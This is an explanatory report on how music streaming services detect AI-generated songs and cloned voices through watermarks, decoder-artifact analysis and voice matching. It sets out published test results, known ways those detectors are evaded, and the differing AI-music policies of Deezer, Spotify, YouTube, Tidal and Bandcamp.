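The public has needed such a tool more since August 2026, when Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content, which leaves only the invisible one (Bonk, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, 2026).

The website is of little use to a platform, though, because it has daily limits and its terms forbid bulk checks by software. These restrictions make sense as a defence, since an attacker could otherwise keep altering and resubmitting a file until the detector failed. But a service that receives tens of thousands of songs a day would need its own arrangement with Google. Gowal and colleagues expect that detectors will eventually check most of what people share on the web.

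TikTok doesn't seem to detect SynthID watermarks yet. In the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, it missed both the OpenAI image and the Runway file, although each carried one.

A detector can only read the marks it was designed for. Rijo reports that by May 2026 Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos and the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio. But Suno is not on the website's list, so a Suno song would come back as "not detected", just like a human recording. The watermarks that Suno has promised for its next model will help streaming services only if the company also gives them a detector that works at their scale.

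If every generator has its own mark, a platform has to run a separate detector for each, which takes more computing time and produces more mistakes. Ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would together flag about 1% of human-made files. A shared system needs only one detector, which can look for the mark and then read from the payload which company's model made the file. But a successful attack on a shared system would affect every company that uses it.

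Open models leave the largest gap, because their users can switch off the watermarking. This is easiest when the mark is added in a separate step after generation, as in SynthID-Image. *MusicMark*'s approach is harder to bypass because the mark is part of generation. But ACE-Step is already available without it, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Publishing the detector with the model would let everyone check files, but it would also make the watermark easier to remove.

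### Catching the careless

Supporters of watermarks can reasonably reply that a watermark is useful even if it can be removed, because most uploaders won't try to remove it. They generate a song or a picture, perhaps trim it, and post it. Many don't know that it carries a mark, and others know but have no reason to care.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of AI songs come from generators whose marks a platform can read, that 80% of uploaders don't tamper with them, and that 95% of untouched marks survive ordinary handling. The platform would then catch 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 46%, of all AI songs. Improving survival from 95% to 99.7% would raise this to 48%, while raising the share of songs with readable marks from 60% to 90% would raise it to 68%. Platforms would therefore probably gain more from access to more detectors than from tougher watermarks.

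Marks also give uploaders more reason to declare honestly. In this example, an uploader who leaves a readable mark in the file has a 95% chance of being detected. By the earlier formula, declaring is then worthwhile if the penalty is at least one nineteenth of what the uploader would lose from a label.

However, fewer uploaders will carelessly leave the mark in if the consequences become harsher. Few people will bother to remove a mark that leads only to a small label, but many more will if it costs them their royalties. Removal will also take no skill once somebody offers it as a simple online service. The uploaders with the most to gain will be the first to use it, and someone who already runs a thousand bot accounts can easily add another step. To catch these uploaders, a platform has to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the mark, such as the sound itself or the pattern of plays.

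## Detecting AI music and cloned voices from the sound

If a song has no declaration, signed metadata or readable watermark, a platform can still analyse the sound. Music generators accidentally leave faint, regular traces in their output, and a detector can learn to recognise these without help from the company behind the generator.

### Traces of the decoder

Most music generators compose a song in a heavily compressed form, then use a decoder to expand it into a waveform with tens of thousands of values a second. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) trained a detector to look for the decoder's traces and ignore the music.

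If the human examples in the training data were mostly classical and the AI examples mostly rap, a classifier could score well just by telling the genres apart. To avoid this, the researchers passed each of 25,000 human recordings through decoders in nine different settings. This gave them ten versions of every song, including the original, with the same notes and bitrate. Nine of the ten had a decoder's traces. The detector classified 99.8% of the test material correctly. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from songs that the model MusicGen had generated from prompts.

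*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), also from Deezer, explains mathematically where the traces come from. Decoders commonly expand a signal with layers called deconvolutions. A layer with a stride of 8 produces eight values for every value it receives, in two steps:

1. It inserts seven zeros after each value.
2. It runs a short learned filter over the result.

Inserting the zeros repeats the signal's frequency spectrum at regular intervals. Signals inside a neural network usually have a constant offset, which appears as a peak at 0 Hz, and each repeat contains a copy of that peak. If the incoming signal has f values a second and the stride is k, the peaks appear at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to ⌊k/2⌋ × f. With 1,000 values a second and a stride of 8, they appear at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. The filter has too few adjustable numbers to remove them all.

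Each further layer copies the peaks of the layers before it. The decoder of the neural codec EnCodec has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together multiply the number of values by 320. At an output rate of 48,000 values a second, peaks can appear every 150 Hz up to 24,000 Hz, for a total of 161.

The positions of the peaks depend on the strides built into the decoder's design, not on what the model learned. The Deezer team checked this by training four copies of another decoder, DAC, on three different music collections, and the peaks were in the same places every time. A developer therefore can't remove them with more or better training data, although a different kind of decoder might avoid them.

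To find the peaks, the detector averages the spectrum over the whole song, which blurs the melody into a smooth curve. It subtracts this curve, keeps the frequencies between 5,000 and 16,000 Hz, and adds up the remaining heights using learned weights. The detector recognised every test song from Suno v3.5 and wrongly flagged 0.03% of human ones. Deezer's head of research told TechRadar that the company "didn't actually need a big AI" for the job.

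The work led to two patent applications in December 2024, according to Deezer's code page, *ismir25 ai music detector*. The European and US patent offices published them in June 2026. According to Wendel, they cover two different methods of finding signatures that distinguish synthetic from authentic content.

Speech generators leave similar traces. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) reports narrow peaks near 6,000 and 10,000 Hz in 200 recordings from the speech model CosyVoice2.

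### Edits that hide the traces

Afchar and colleagues also edited the test tracks in ways that anyone with ordinary audio software could. They had not trained their detector on such edits. The figures below for AI tracks are averages over the nine decoder settings.

| Edit | AI tracks caught | Human tracks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Equalisation | 96% | 99.7% |
| Reverberation | 94% | 99.7% |
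| Time stretch of up to 20% | 78% | 99.4% |
| MP3 at 64 kbit/s | 49% | 99.3% |
| Pitch shift of up to 2 semitones | 34% | 99.4% |
| White noise | 33% | 99.9% |
| Opus at 64 kbit/s | 30% | 99.5% |
| AAC at 64 kbit/s | 17% | 99.7% |

A pitch shift moves the peaks away from the positions the classifier uses to identify AI tracks. For EnCodec, the share of AI tracks caught fell to about 1%. The results for human tracks barely changed, because the detector seems to label a track as human unless it finds traces of a decoder. These edits therefore help AI songs evade detection without causing human musicians to be falsely accused.

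Overall accuracy obscures how poorly the detector handled AAC compression. It missed most of the AI-generated tracks but still scored 58%, because human tracks counted for half the score and it classified nearly all of them correctly.

The compression in this test was harsher than a streaming service would normally use. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of Deezer's peak-finding method and tested it at 128 kbit/s. It missed 12% of AI clips after MP3 compression and 8% after AAC. But when they shifted the pitch by one or two semitones and changed the speed by 10%, it missed 94%. Pitch shifts also defeated every audio watermark that Wen and colleagues tested, so a single edit can defeat both the detector and the watermark.

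Afchar and colleagues could restore high accuracy by training on the edits, but they warned that there would always be another edit that the detector had not seen. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, chose to build resistance to speed changes into the detector. Playing a song at α times its normal speed multiplies every frequency f by α, and

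log(αf) = log f + log α.

On a logarithmic scale, every peak therefore moves the same distance. The new detector slides its stored pattern along the scale until it finds the best match. The distance also shows how much someone changed the speed, which a human reviewer can check.

The newer method was tested on Suno v5 songs played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. The published scores imply that it caught about 98% of them. The older method caught about 60% when trained on songs altered in the same way, and less than 1% when trained only on unaltered songs.

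Shifting a song's pitch without changing its length is still a problem for the new detector, which caught only about one in six Suno v5 songs after this edit. It still usually gave AI songs higher scores than human ones, though, so a lower threshold might catch many of the songs it missed.

### Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar musicians

The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, so a detector may fail when a company releases a new decoder. Afchar and colleagues found that a detector trained on one decoder usually recognised it at other quality settings, but almost never recognised a decoder from a different family. The simple formula in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* detected nearly all songs from two Suno versions it had not seen in training, but only 40% of songs from an unseen Udio model, probably because Udio had changed its architecture.

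Liu and colleagues tested this more systematically with ten generators, leaving a different one out of training each time. Their copy of Deezer's method missed 2% of clips when the left-out generator was Suno, 61% when it was Udio and 97% when it was Google's Lyria RealTime. Large neural networks that analyse the whole spectrum did far better. ResNet18, for example, missed at most 1% of the clips from any left-out generator.

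The larger networks did less well, however, on unfamiliar human music. Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on 8,672 tracks that people had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before Suno or Udio existed. ResNet18 had produced almost no false positives in the main test, but it flagged 72% of these tracks as AI-generated, compared with 6% for Deezer's method.

The likely explanation is a problem that Afchar and colleagues had tried to avoid: the human music in the main test came from the same two collections as the human music in training. ResNet18 may have learned to recognise those collections and treat everything else as AI. This would also explain why it did so well on generators that were not in its training data. A near-perfect benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will treat a platform's own musicians fairly.

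Detection is also harder when the music is short or somebody is talking over it. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026) reports that detectors built for streaming perform much worse under broadcast conditions. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) used 40 hours of real television, on which two detectors that were nearly perfect on clean music gave overlapping scores to AI and human music, even though one had been trained for broadcasts. Detection is easier for streaming services because distributors send them complete, clean tracks. Social networks, where music often plays quietly behind a voice, probably face conditions closer to television.

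### Company claims and outside tests

Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of the French music research institute IRCAM, supplies the detector behind Tidal's ban. The company claims 99% accuracy and a false positive rate below 0.02%, according to *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026). *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (RTL, 2026), the French broadcaster's July interview with Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says that Deezer filters 99.9% of AI-generated music.

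Independent researchers have tested Ircam Amplify's product and Deezer's published method, with much less flattering results.

| Detector | Test | AI tracks missed | Human tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ircam Amplify | Liu and colleagues, ten generators | 29% | 9% |
| Resemble AI | Liu and colleagues, ten generators | 35% | 71% |
| Deezer's method, trained on the test's generators | Liu and colleagues, ten generators | 3% | 2% |
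| Deezer's public code | Oh, mixed sources | 38% | 7% |

Ircam Amplify's detector wrongly flagged 9% of the 1,990 human clips as AI-generated, or about 179. At the error rate the company claims, it would have flagged none or perhaps one. That difference is very large for a service that screens tens of thousands of songs a day.

Ircam Amplify may do better on Tidal than in this test for several reasons. The test clips were only ten seconds long, and nearly all the research detectors improved when Liu and colleagues gave them 30 seconds. The researchers also counted any score above 0.5 as AI, whereas a platform can require a much higher score before it removes a song, which would reduce false accusations but let more AI songs through. Many of the missed clips came from older research models that few people use to fill streaming catalogues. For example, the detector missed 93% of the clips from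 the original Riffusion.

The detector missed none of the 250 Suno clips in the test, but it missed 30% of the Udio songs. Houghton reports that 94% of the tracks Tidal has identified as fully AI-generated come from Suno. Tidal can count only the tracks the detector finds, so if it misses Udio songs at the same rate there, the 94% exaggerates Suno's share. The Suno clips in the test also came from versions 2 to 3.5, which are now old.

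In an earlier test on 30,000 full tracks, described in *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) found that resampling the audio to 22.05 kHz easily fooled a commercial detector. Dugelay and colleagues identify the detector as Ircam Amplify's. Resampling removes everything above about 11,000 Hz, which many listeners would hardly notice. Ircam Amplify may have fixed this since, but in the 2026 test its detector still missed 64% of AI clips after ordinary MP3 compression.

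*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) tested public AI-music detectors on a collection that Oh had checked for overlap with the detectors' training data. Deezer's research code caught 97% of one set of Suno songs and 88% of Udio songs, but only 33% of songs from a mixed collection of other systems. It wrongly flagged 2% of human tracks from the Free Music Archive and 21% of a harder set from the web. The 21% is only about eight of 38 tracks, so the true rate could be quite different. Two other public detectors did worse than guessing, because they tended to give human songs higher AI scores than AI songs.

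Oh points out that the public code isn't the detector Deezer runs on its service. None of these tests covers Deezer's deployed detector, so they neither confirm nor refute the 99.9% figure. That figure is also hard to interpret, because Deezer can count the AI songs its detector catches in its catalogue but not the ones it misses. Deezer could measure the miss rate on songs whose origin it already knows, but the result would depend on which generators the test included.

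Wendel writes that Deezer can extend its detector to almost any generator once it has example songs, and that it has made progress on detecting AI music without examples. Published research strongly supports the first claim. Detection without examples would be more valuable, but the public evidence is against the claim of progress. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, say that their detector and other leading ones need retraining for new generators.

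Retraining a detector takes little time or computing power. Dugelay and colleagues trained theirs in under five minutes on an ordinary graphics card. If a service notices a new generator quickly, it can probably make a few thousand songs with it and retrain its detector to recognize them within days. The researchers advise platforms to use detection scores as one signal for a human reviewer, because a false accusation can do lasting harm to a musician's income and reputation.

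### Songs that are partly AI

The research detectors are trained on songs that are either entirely human or entirely decoder output, so their scores are hard to interpret when a song mixes the two. In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the parts in 240 multitrack recordings, such as the drums or the vocals, with versions passed through EnCodec. They then measured how much of each mix's sound energy came from the EnCodec versions.

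A detector that was over 99% accurate on entirely real or entirely artificial tracks gave a median score of only 0.10 when 40–50% of a track's audio energy was artificial. The score rose to about 0.97 once the artificial share passed 90%. A platform therefore can't read a score of 0.10 as "10% AI". Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the share directly, and its estimates were off by about 8 percentage points on average.

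Detection depends on which instruments are AI-generated, as well as how much of the song is. Drums and guitars have a lot of energy at the frequencies where the traces are easiest to see, while bass has very little. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, found a similar imbalance between vocals and accompaniment. They mixed 150 songs in which only one of the two had been through a decoder. The table shows how often a standard detector classified the whole song as AI-generated.

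| Volume of the artificial part | Artificial vocals, human backing | Human vocals, artificial backing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 decibels lower | 12% | 97% |
| Unchanged | 55% | 99% |
| 12 decibels higher | 89% | 100% |

A detector like this one would almost certainly flag a singer's own vocals over an AI-generated backing track, just as it would flag a song made entirely from a prompt. Tidal's ban covers only fully AI-generated music, so the singer's song should be allowed. An AI voice over a human band, as in "I Run", has roughly an even chance of passing as human. Both studies used human recordings passed through a codec, so these numbers may change with real generators and professional mastering.

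When Rigaud and colleagues used software to separate the vocals from the backing and tested each part, the detector flagged as artificial 95% of genuine vocals that had come from a mix with artificial backing. The separation software had apparently spread the traces of AI generation over both parts. Their better method leaves the mix intact and uses separation only to estimate how loud each part is at each moment and frequency. If the AI score rises when the singer comes in and falls when she stops, the vocals are probably artificial.

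Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026), in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection*, extended the idea to a single model that can check different instruments. The model worked well for vocals, drums and guitar but less well for bass. They concluded that the quality of the separation software is now the main obstacle.

When musicians perform an AI-written song themselves, the recording contains no AI-generated sound to detect. Tidal has accepted this for now and, according to Houghton, will act only against AI-generated recordings, not compositions.

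The reverse error, flagging human music as AI, is more worrying for musicians. Deezer's researchers trained their first detector to classify human performances as AI if they had been through a decoder. A musician who uses a neural tool to clean up or compress her own recording could leave the same kind of trace. Tidal explicitly allows AI stem separation, and Rigaud and colleagues note that the separation program they used contains deconvolution layers. It didn't seem to affect their results, but other programs might. A streaming service that adopted neural codecs for its own files could also make every song it converted look AI-generated.

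### Matching a singer's voice

To find cloned voices, a platform has to compare each upload with the voices of particular people, and those people have to take part. Detecting the traces a decoder leaves in the audio isn't enough, because they don't show whether the singer sounds like Drake.

On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a tool that detects cloned voices, for artists and their representatives. Diab writes that many artists already use YouTube's earlier likeness tool, which finds AI-generated videos with their faces. But the earlier tool doesn't help when someone posts a song in a cloned voice with a still picture.

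YouTube presents the voice tool as a successor to Content ID. The two systems and an AI detector answer different questions:

| | AI music detector | Content ID | YouTube's voice tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Traces of a decoder | Material from a known recording | An AI imitation of an enrolled singer |
| What the artist must do | Nothing | Supply the recording, usually through a label | Enrol |
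| A new song in a cloned voice | Flags it as AI but can't say whose voice it is | Finds nothing, unless the song reuses a recording | Should find it |
| What the artist can do about a match | Depends on the platform | Block it or earn money from it | Request removal or leave it up |

Universal had to report copies of "Heart on My Sleeve" one at a time. If the tool had existed then and Drake or The Weeknd had enrolled, YouTube could have looked for every copy, with or without the producer's tag.

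Artists can't earn money from the imitations that the voice tool finds, so they lack the financial incentive that Content ID gives rights-holders to leave copies online. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Diab left open the possibility of letting artists earn money from imitations later.

Content ID's task is also easier to define. An upload either contains part of a particular recording or it doesn't, though the system sometimes gets this wrong. Resemblance between voices is a matter of degree. The voice tool therefore has to determine both whether a voice is close enough to the artist's and whether AI produced it. If it checked only for resemblance, artists could ask YouTube to remove recordings by human singers who naturally sound like them.

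In the case of "I Run", the tool might well match the producer's altered voice to Jorja Smith's, but a match could not show whether he had meant to imitate her or whether the AI had been trained on her recordings.

False matches also become more likely as more artists enroll. If the tool wrongly matches a given song to a given artist once in a million comparisons, and 10,000 artists have enrolled, each new song has about a 1% chance of a false match. These figures are invented, and YouTube did not publish an error rate with its announcement. The artist reviews each match, so a mistake doesn't lead straight to a removal, but a famous singer's staff could have many matches to check.

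Letting the artist decide also settles the question of consent, since she knows which clones she approved. But the tool covers only YouTube and does nothing for singers who haven't enrolled. A similar tool at Spotify would not have caught the fake song on Blaze Foley's page, because the song used his name but not his voice.

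## What streaming services do with AI tracks

A streaming service that decides a track is AI-generated can label it, keep it out of recommendations (demotion), stop paying for it (demonetisation) or remove it. These run roughly from least to most severe, but the order depends on whether the uploader wants listeners or money.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a song gets 10,000 plays a month and earns €0.004 per play. Recommendations and playlists account for 6,000 of those plays, and an AI label would put off one listener in ten. The table compares this song with one whose 10,000 plays all come from bots the service hasn't detected.

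| Sanction | Plays by real listeners | Income with real listeners | Income with bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | €40 | €40 |
| Label | 9,000 | €36 | €40 |
| Demotion | 4,000 | €16 | €40 |
| Demonetisation | 10,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Removal | 0 | €0 | €0 |

An amateur who mainly wants to be heard would probably rather lose the €40 than the 6,000 listeners. The fraudster loses no money when a track is labeled or demoted, and loses no more when it is removed if the service has already stopped paying.

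### The shared pool

Subscription services generally pay for a track based on its share of all streams, rather than a fixed price per play. If a service has R euros to pay out for a month and counts S streams in total, a track with s streams earns R × s/S. Real contracts are more complicated, but fake plays hurt other musicians because they increase S, which reduces what each genuine stream earns.

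On Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks draw 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If the AI share is 2%, fraudulent streams of these tracks make up at most 1.7% of all streams and would take up to €1.7 million from a €100 million royalty pool. The maximum loss would be €850,000 at a 1% share and €2.55 million at 3%.

Deezer leaves manipulated streams out of its royalty calculation, so the money stays in the pool. A musician with 0.01% of all streams would earn €10,000 if Deezer counted the manipulated streams and about €10,173 if it excluded them all.

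After that exclusion, real people's plays of AI tracks would still earn about €305,000 of the €100 million. If Deezer had already caught every bot, refusing to pay for any AI music would save only that amount for other musicians. It probably hasn't, so demonetising the tracks would also stop payments for fake plays it had missed. Deezer has not taken this step, and in October Wendel described demonetisation and removal as possible future steps that needed careful consideration.

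A service that pays royalties from a fixed pool saves no money by demonetising AI tracks. The money goes to other rights-holders in proportion to their streams, so the companies with the largest catalogues gain the most. Music executives lobbied YouTube for months to exclude fully AI-generated songs from subscription payouts and pressed Spotify to do the same, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarises.

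### The rules in December 2026

The services differ in which tracks they penalise as well as in how severely.

| Service | What the rule covers | Label | Recommendations | Royalties | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | Yes | Excluded | Paid, except for manipulated streams | Not for AI use alone |
| Spotify | Artists with a photorealistic AI-generated identity | AI Persona badge | Excluded by default | No change announced | Not for the badge; spam and unauthorised voice clones are separate violations |
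| YouTube | Fully AI-generated tracks | Yes, and also on tracks with substantial AI use | Less low-quality AI music | No subscription money; advertising money still possible | Not for AI use alone |
| Tidal, until 8 December | Wholly AI-generated recordings | Yes | Listeners can switch them off | None | Fraud and impersonation |
| Tidal, from 9 December | Wholly AI-generated recordings | – | – | – | All of them |
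| Qobuz | AI-generated tracks | Yes | Excluded | No AI rule reported | Impersonation and manipulated plays |
| Bandcamp | Music made wholly or in substantial part by AI | – | – | – | Not permitted |

Wendel reports that Deezer excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. AI tracks still appear in search results, but the company plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that hides AI-generated tracks and albums, and the artists behind them, from those results.

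Qobuz, a smaller service that specialises in high-quality audio, announced its detection system in February 2026. Giella groups Qobuz with Deezer as services that label AI music and don't recommend it.

Bandcamp is mainly a shop where fans buy music directly from artists. In January it banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). Despite the article's headline, the ban also covers music that is only partly AI-generated, if that part is substantial. The original version of "I Run", with its AI-altered lead vocal, might well have violated Bandcamp's rule but not Tidal's. Bandcamp also prohibits using AI to imitate other artists or their styles. The ban on imitating styles could be very broad, since most musicians borrow from others.

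The table leaves out Apple Music and Amazon Music. Apple Music is adding labels but has announced no further penalty. According to Giella, Amazon has systems against deception, spam and impersonation but no other explicit policy on AI music.

### Spotify's AI Persona badge

Spotify bases its AI persona badge on an artist's public identity, not the music, so a singer who performs everything herself but uses generated portraits can lose her recommendations. Spotify's help page *AI Persona Badging* limits the badge to photorealistic, human-like identities, so someone who generates every song can avoid it by using a cartoon or a plain logo as a profile picture.

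The demotion applies to playlists compiled by Spotify's editors and to automatic recommendations. Spotify makes an exception for listeners who show deliberate interest, for example by following an AI Persona. To win new listeners, an AI Persona has to rely on search, links from other sites and users' own playlists. The Velvet Sundown's songs appeared in playlists that Spotify generated, so this rule would probably have kept many of the band's early listeners from finding it.

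Spotify said the badge was a response to listeners' annoyance at discovering that a seemingly human artist is artificial. This is a good reason to label artists but a weaker reason to demote them, because Spotify stops recommending music even by artists who openly declare an AI Persona and so aren't misleading anyone. In the same announcement, Spotify also said it wants its recommendations to favour "authentic artists building careers in music", which fits the demotion better.

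By October 2026, Spotify had put the badge on thousands of profiles and separately verified more than 300,000 artists as real people, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). In August, it said that verified artists made up over 99% of the artists listeners actively search for. Many other profiles have neither mark, including those of obscure human musicians and AI acts that Spotify hasn't reviewed, so listeners can't tell from the absence of both whether an artist is human.

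### What Spotify's 75 million and 50 million mean

Spotify has cited 75 million removed tracks at least three times. In September 2025, it said it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, as quoted in BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules*. Sam Duboff, a Spotify marketing and policy director, repeated the number in July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI 'slop' tracks from its platform* (2026). In October 2026, Spotify reported more than 75 million removals for serious or repeated violations of its rules, but EconoTimes notes that it did not specify a period.

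Spotify was most likely repeating its 2025 count, because a running total would almost certainly have grown noticeably in more than a year. If so, it has published no new figure for removals since that count.

The number of AI-generated tracks among the 75 million is also unknown. Spotify called the tracks spam, but many reports described them as AI-generated. For instance, TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) states that Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks "in 2025 alone", which changes the period as well as the description.

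Deezer's figures suggest a rough upper limit on how many of the 75 million tracks Spotify removed were fully AI-generated. In January 2026, after the 12 months in which Spotify removed them, Deezer was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. A full year at that rate would be about 22 million tracks, or 29% of 75 million. If Spotify received about as much AI music as Deezer, most of the tracks it removed were therefore not fully AI-generated. Spotify is a much bigger target for spammers, though, so the AI-generated share could be higher.

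Much of this spam doesn't require AI, which mainly makes the tracks cheap to produce. The filter that Spotify announced in September 2025 targets mass uploads, duplicates with altered metadata, tracks just over 30 seconds long and attempts to manipulate search results, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. Spammers keep tracks that short because a play on Spotify earns a royalty after 30 seconds, as MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform* explains. A bot that plays 31-second tracks in full can generate 2,787 paid plays a day, compared with 480 for three-minute songs.

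The 50 million figure, also from October 2026, counts tracks that Spotify kept out of recommendations. *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026) notes that the company hasn't necessarily deleted them. EconoTimes dates these exclusions to 2026, while McNeal dates them to the last year. The total combines spam with what Spotify calls "slop", and the AI share is again unknown. Adding the two figures to get 125 million would be a mistake, because they may cover different periods and include some of the same tracks.

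Spotify says it began by examining tracks that listeners were skipping, ignoring or rejecting, and found that they were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). It combines this feedback with upload patterns, metadata and the results of several outside AI detectors. "No single signal catches slop or spam on its own," the company says in a statement quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). An AI song that people enjoy therefore has a reasonable chance of staying in recommendations, as long as its artist doesn't have an AI Persona badge.

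### YouTube pays for partial AI

YouTube's payout rule, announced on 4 December, depends on whether any of a track is human-made. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) summarises the categories in the company's guide for music partners:

- A track is fully generated if a generator produced all of it, even if somebody refined it over many prompts.
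- It is partly generated if, for example, an artist sings and plays over a generated string section.
- It contains no generative material if the artist used only tools such as standard pitch correction or automated mastering.

Only fully generated tracks lose their subscription income. A song performed entirely by humans counts as partly generated if its video has AI visuals, but it still earns subscription income.

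This creates a large difference in pay between two nearly identical tracks. Boles (2026) argues in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* that uploaders will add a human vocal or a sampled instrument to move into the paid category. Recording a real guitar part would make sense for a song that earns $200, but not for 10,000 songs that earn ten cents each. A mass uploader could instead have software add a human-recorded sample to every track. The guide's published examples don't make clear whether that would be enough to qualify for payment.

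Detection errors could also deny royalties to human performers. Constantin reports that YouTube identifies fully AI-generated tracks using its own technology, uploaders' disclosures and watermarks, and that it can classify a track when the partner leaves the AI field blank. A singer who records her own vocals over an AI backing track should be paid, but a detector may mistake the mix for a fully AI-generated song. She would then depend on her declaration and on YouTube believing it. The company has not explained how to contest a royalty decision.

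Fully AI-generated tracks can still earn advertising money if they meet YouTube's originality rules. YouTube may treat this money differently from payments out of a common pool because each advertisement earns money for a specific video, so sharing it with the uploader takes less from other musicians. But advertising money still leaves some financial reason to upload generated songs in bulk, so YouTube also plans to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks generated by AI", according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026).

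Diab, who announced the rule, told the Financial Times that cheap AI tracks were taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect so far was not significant. Both can be true. If YouTube resembles Deezer, where real plays of AI tracks are worth only about 0.3% of the pool, it is acting before the sum becomes large.

### Tidal's move from labels to a ban

Tidal tried milder sanctions first. It published its AI policy on 29 June 2026 and began labelling wholly AI-generated recordings on 15 July. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* dates the loss of royalties from 29 June, but Tidal's help page at the time gave 15 July. Listeners could switch off all labelled recordings, and Tidal removed recordings involved in fraud or impersonation.

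On 24 November, Tidal announced that existing measures weren't enough. From 9 December, it will delete the AI-made recordings already on its service, forbid distributors from delivering new ones and reject any identified as AI-made in their metadata. It expects to finish the deletions by the beginning of 2027.

Tidal said its main reasons were that AI tracks were burying the music its subscribers wanted and that some impersonated real artists. It had already removed over 65,000 tracks suspected of copying artists' names. The company also reported that 96% of the roughly 27 million recordings it had tagged as AI had not been streamed in the previous three months.

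The 96% figure covers only three months, although Tidal's head, Robert Andersen, described it as the share of AI songs that "receive zero plays at all". Tidal was paying nothing for AI recordings during those months, so fraudsters had no financial reason to have bots play them. Bots may have played many of the tracks heavily before July. Tidal also didn't publish the equivalent figure for human recordings, many of which presumably go unplayed for three months too.

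Even so, the figure helps explain why Tidal could go further than its competitors. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, argues that deleting tracks almost nobody plays costs the company little and saves it the expense of storing, indexing and recommending them. An unplayed track can also clutter search results or turn up under the wrong artist's name, as GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) adds, and demonetisation doesn't prevent either problem.

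Demonetisation didn't stop the uploads either, probably because Tidal is small. Distributors typically send a release to many services at once, so uploaders who hope to earn money on Spotify have no reason to stop just because Tidal won't pay. The ban may not deter them. Andersen expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 submissions a day, which suggests he doesn't think uploaders will give up soon.

He also estimates that Tidal will delete 29 million songs in total, 2 million more than it had tagged. Boles notes that none of the reports explains the difference. New deliveries could account for much of it, since at 80,000 a day, another 1.2 million would arrive between the announcement and 9 December.

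A ban makes detection errors more serious. According to Houghton, the 27 million tagged recordings are 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, which leaves about 400 million others. Tidal's supplier claims a false positive rate of at most 0.02%. At that rate, a scan of 400 million human recordings could wrongly flag up to 80,000. Until now, musicians whose recordings were wrongly flagged lost royalties and had a misleading label, but from 9 December Tidal could remove the recordings.

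Musicians can appeal through a support form, but the wording excludes some who may need it. Tidal's *AI Policy* invites appeals from people whose tracks were wrongly identified as wholly AI-generated and who "did not use AI to create the recording". The ban allows a singer to use an AI backing track, but if a detector misidentified her song as wholly AI-generated, she couldn't appeal under the policy's literal wording. Tidal may be more flexible in practice, and an earlier version of the page said it might consider additional information about how the artist made the music.

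Tidal concedes in its policy that a track that is 99% AI-generated may escape the label. It acts only on wholly AI-generated recordings because it doesn't trust detection enough to cover more, but it plans to include "substantially" AI-generated ones as detection improves. Its rule would then be closer to Bandcamp's. Uploaders would have less reason to add a token human part, but there would be more room for argument about what "substantially" means.

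### Listeners' taste and musicians' income

In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) objects that excluding AI music from recommendations protects a class of producers and has little to do with what listeners like. He argues that services can already address each real problem without a rule against AI. A label corrects a misleading artist identity. When listeners skip a song they dislike, the algorithm stops suggesting it. Services can also punish people who manipulate plays or spam the catalog with thousands of near-identical tracks.

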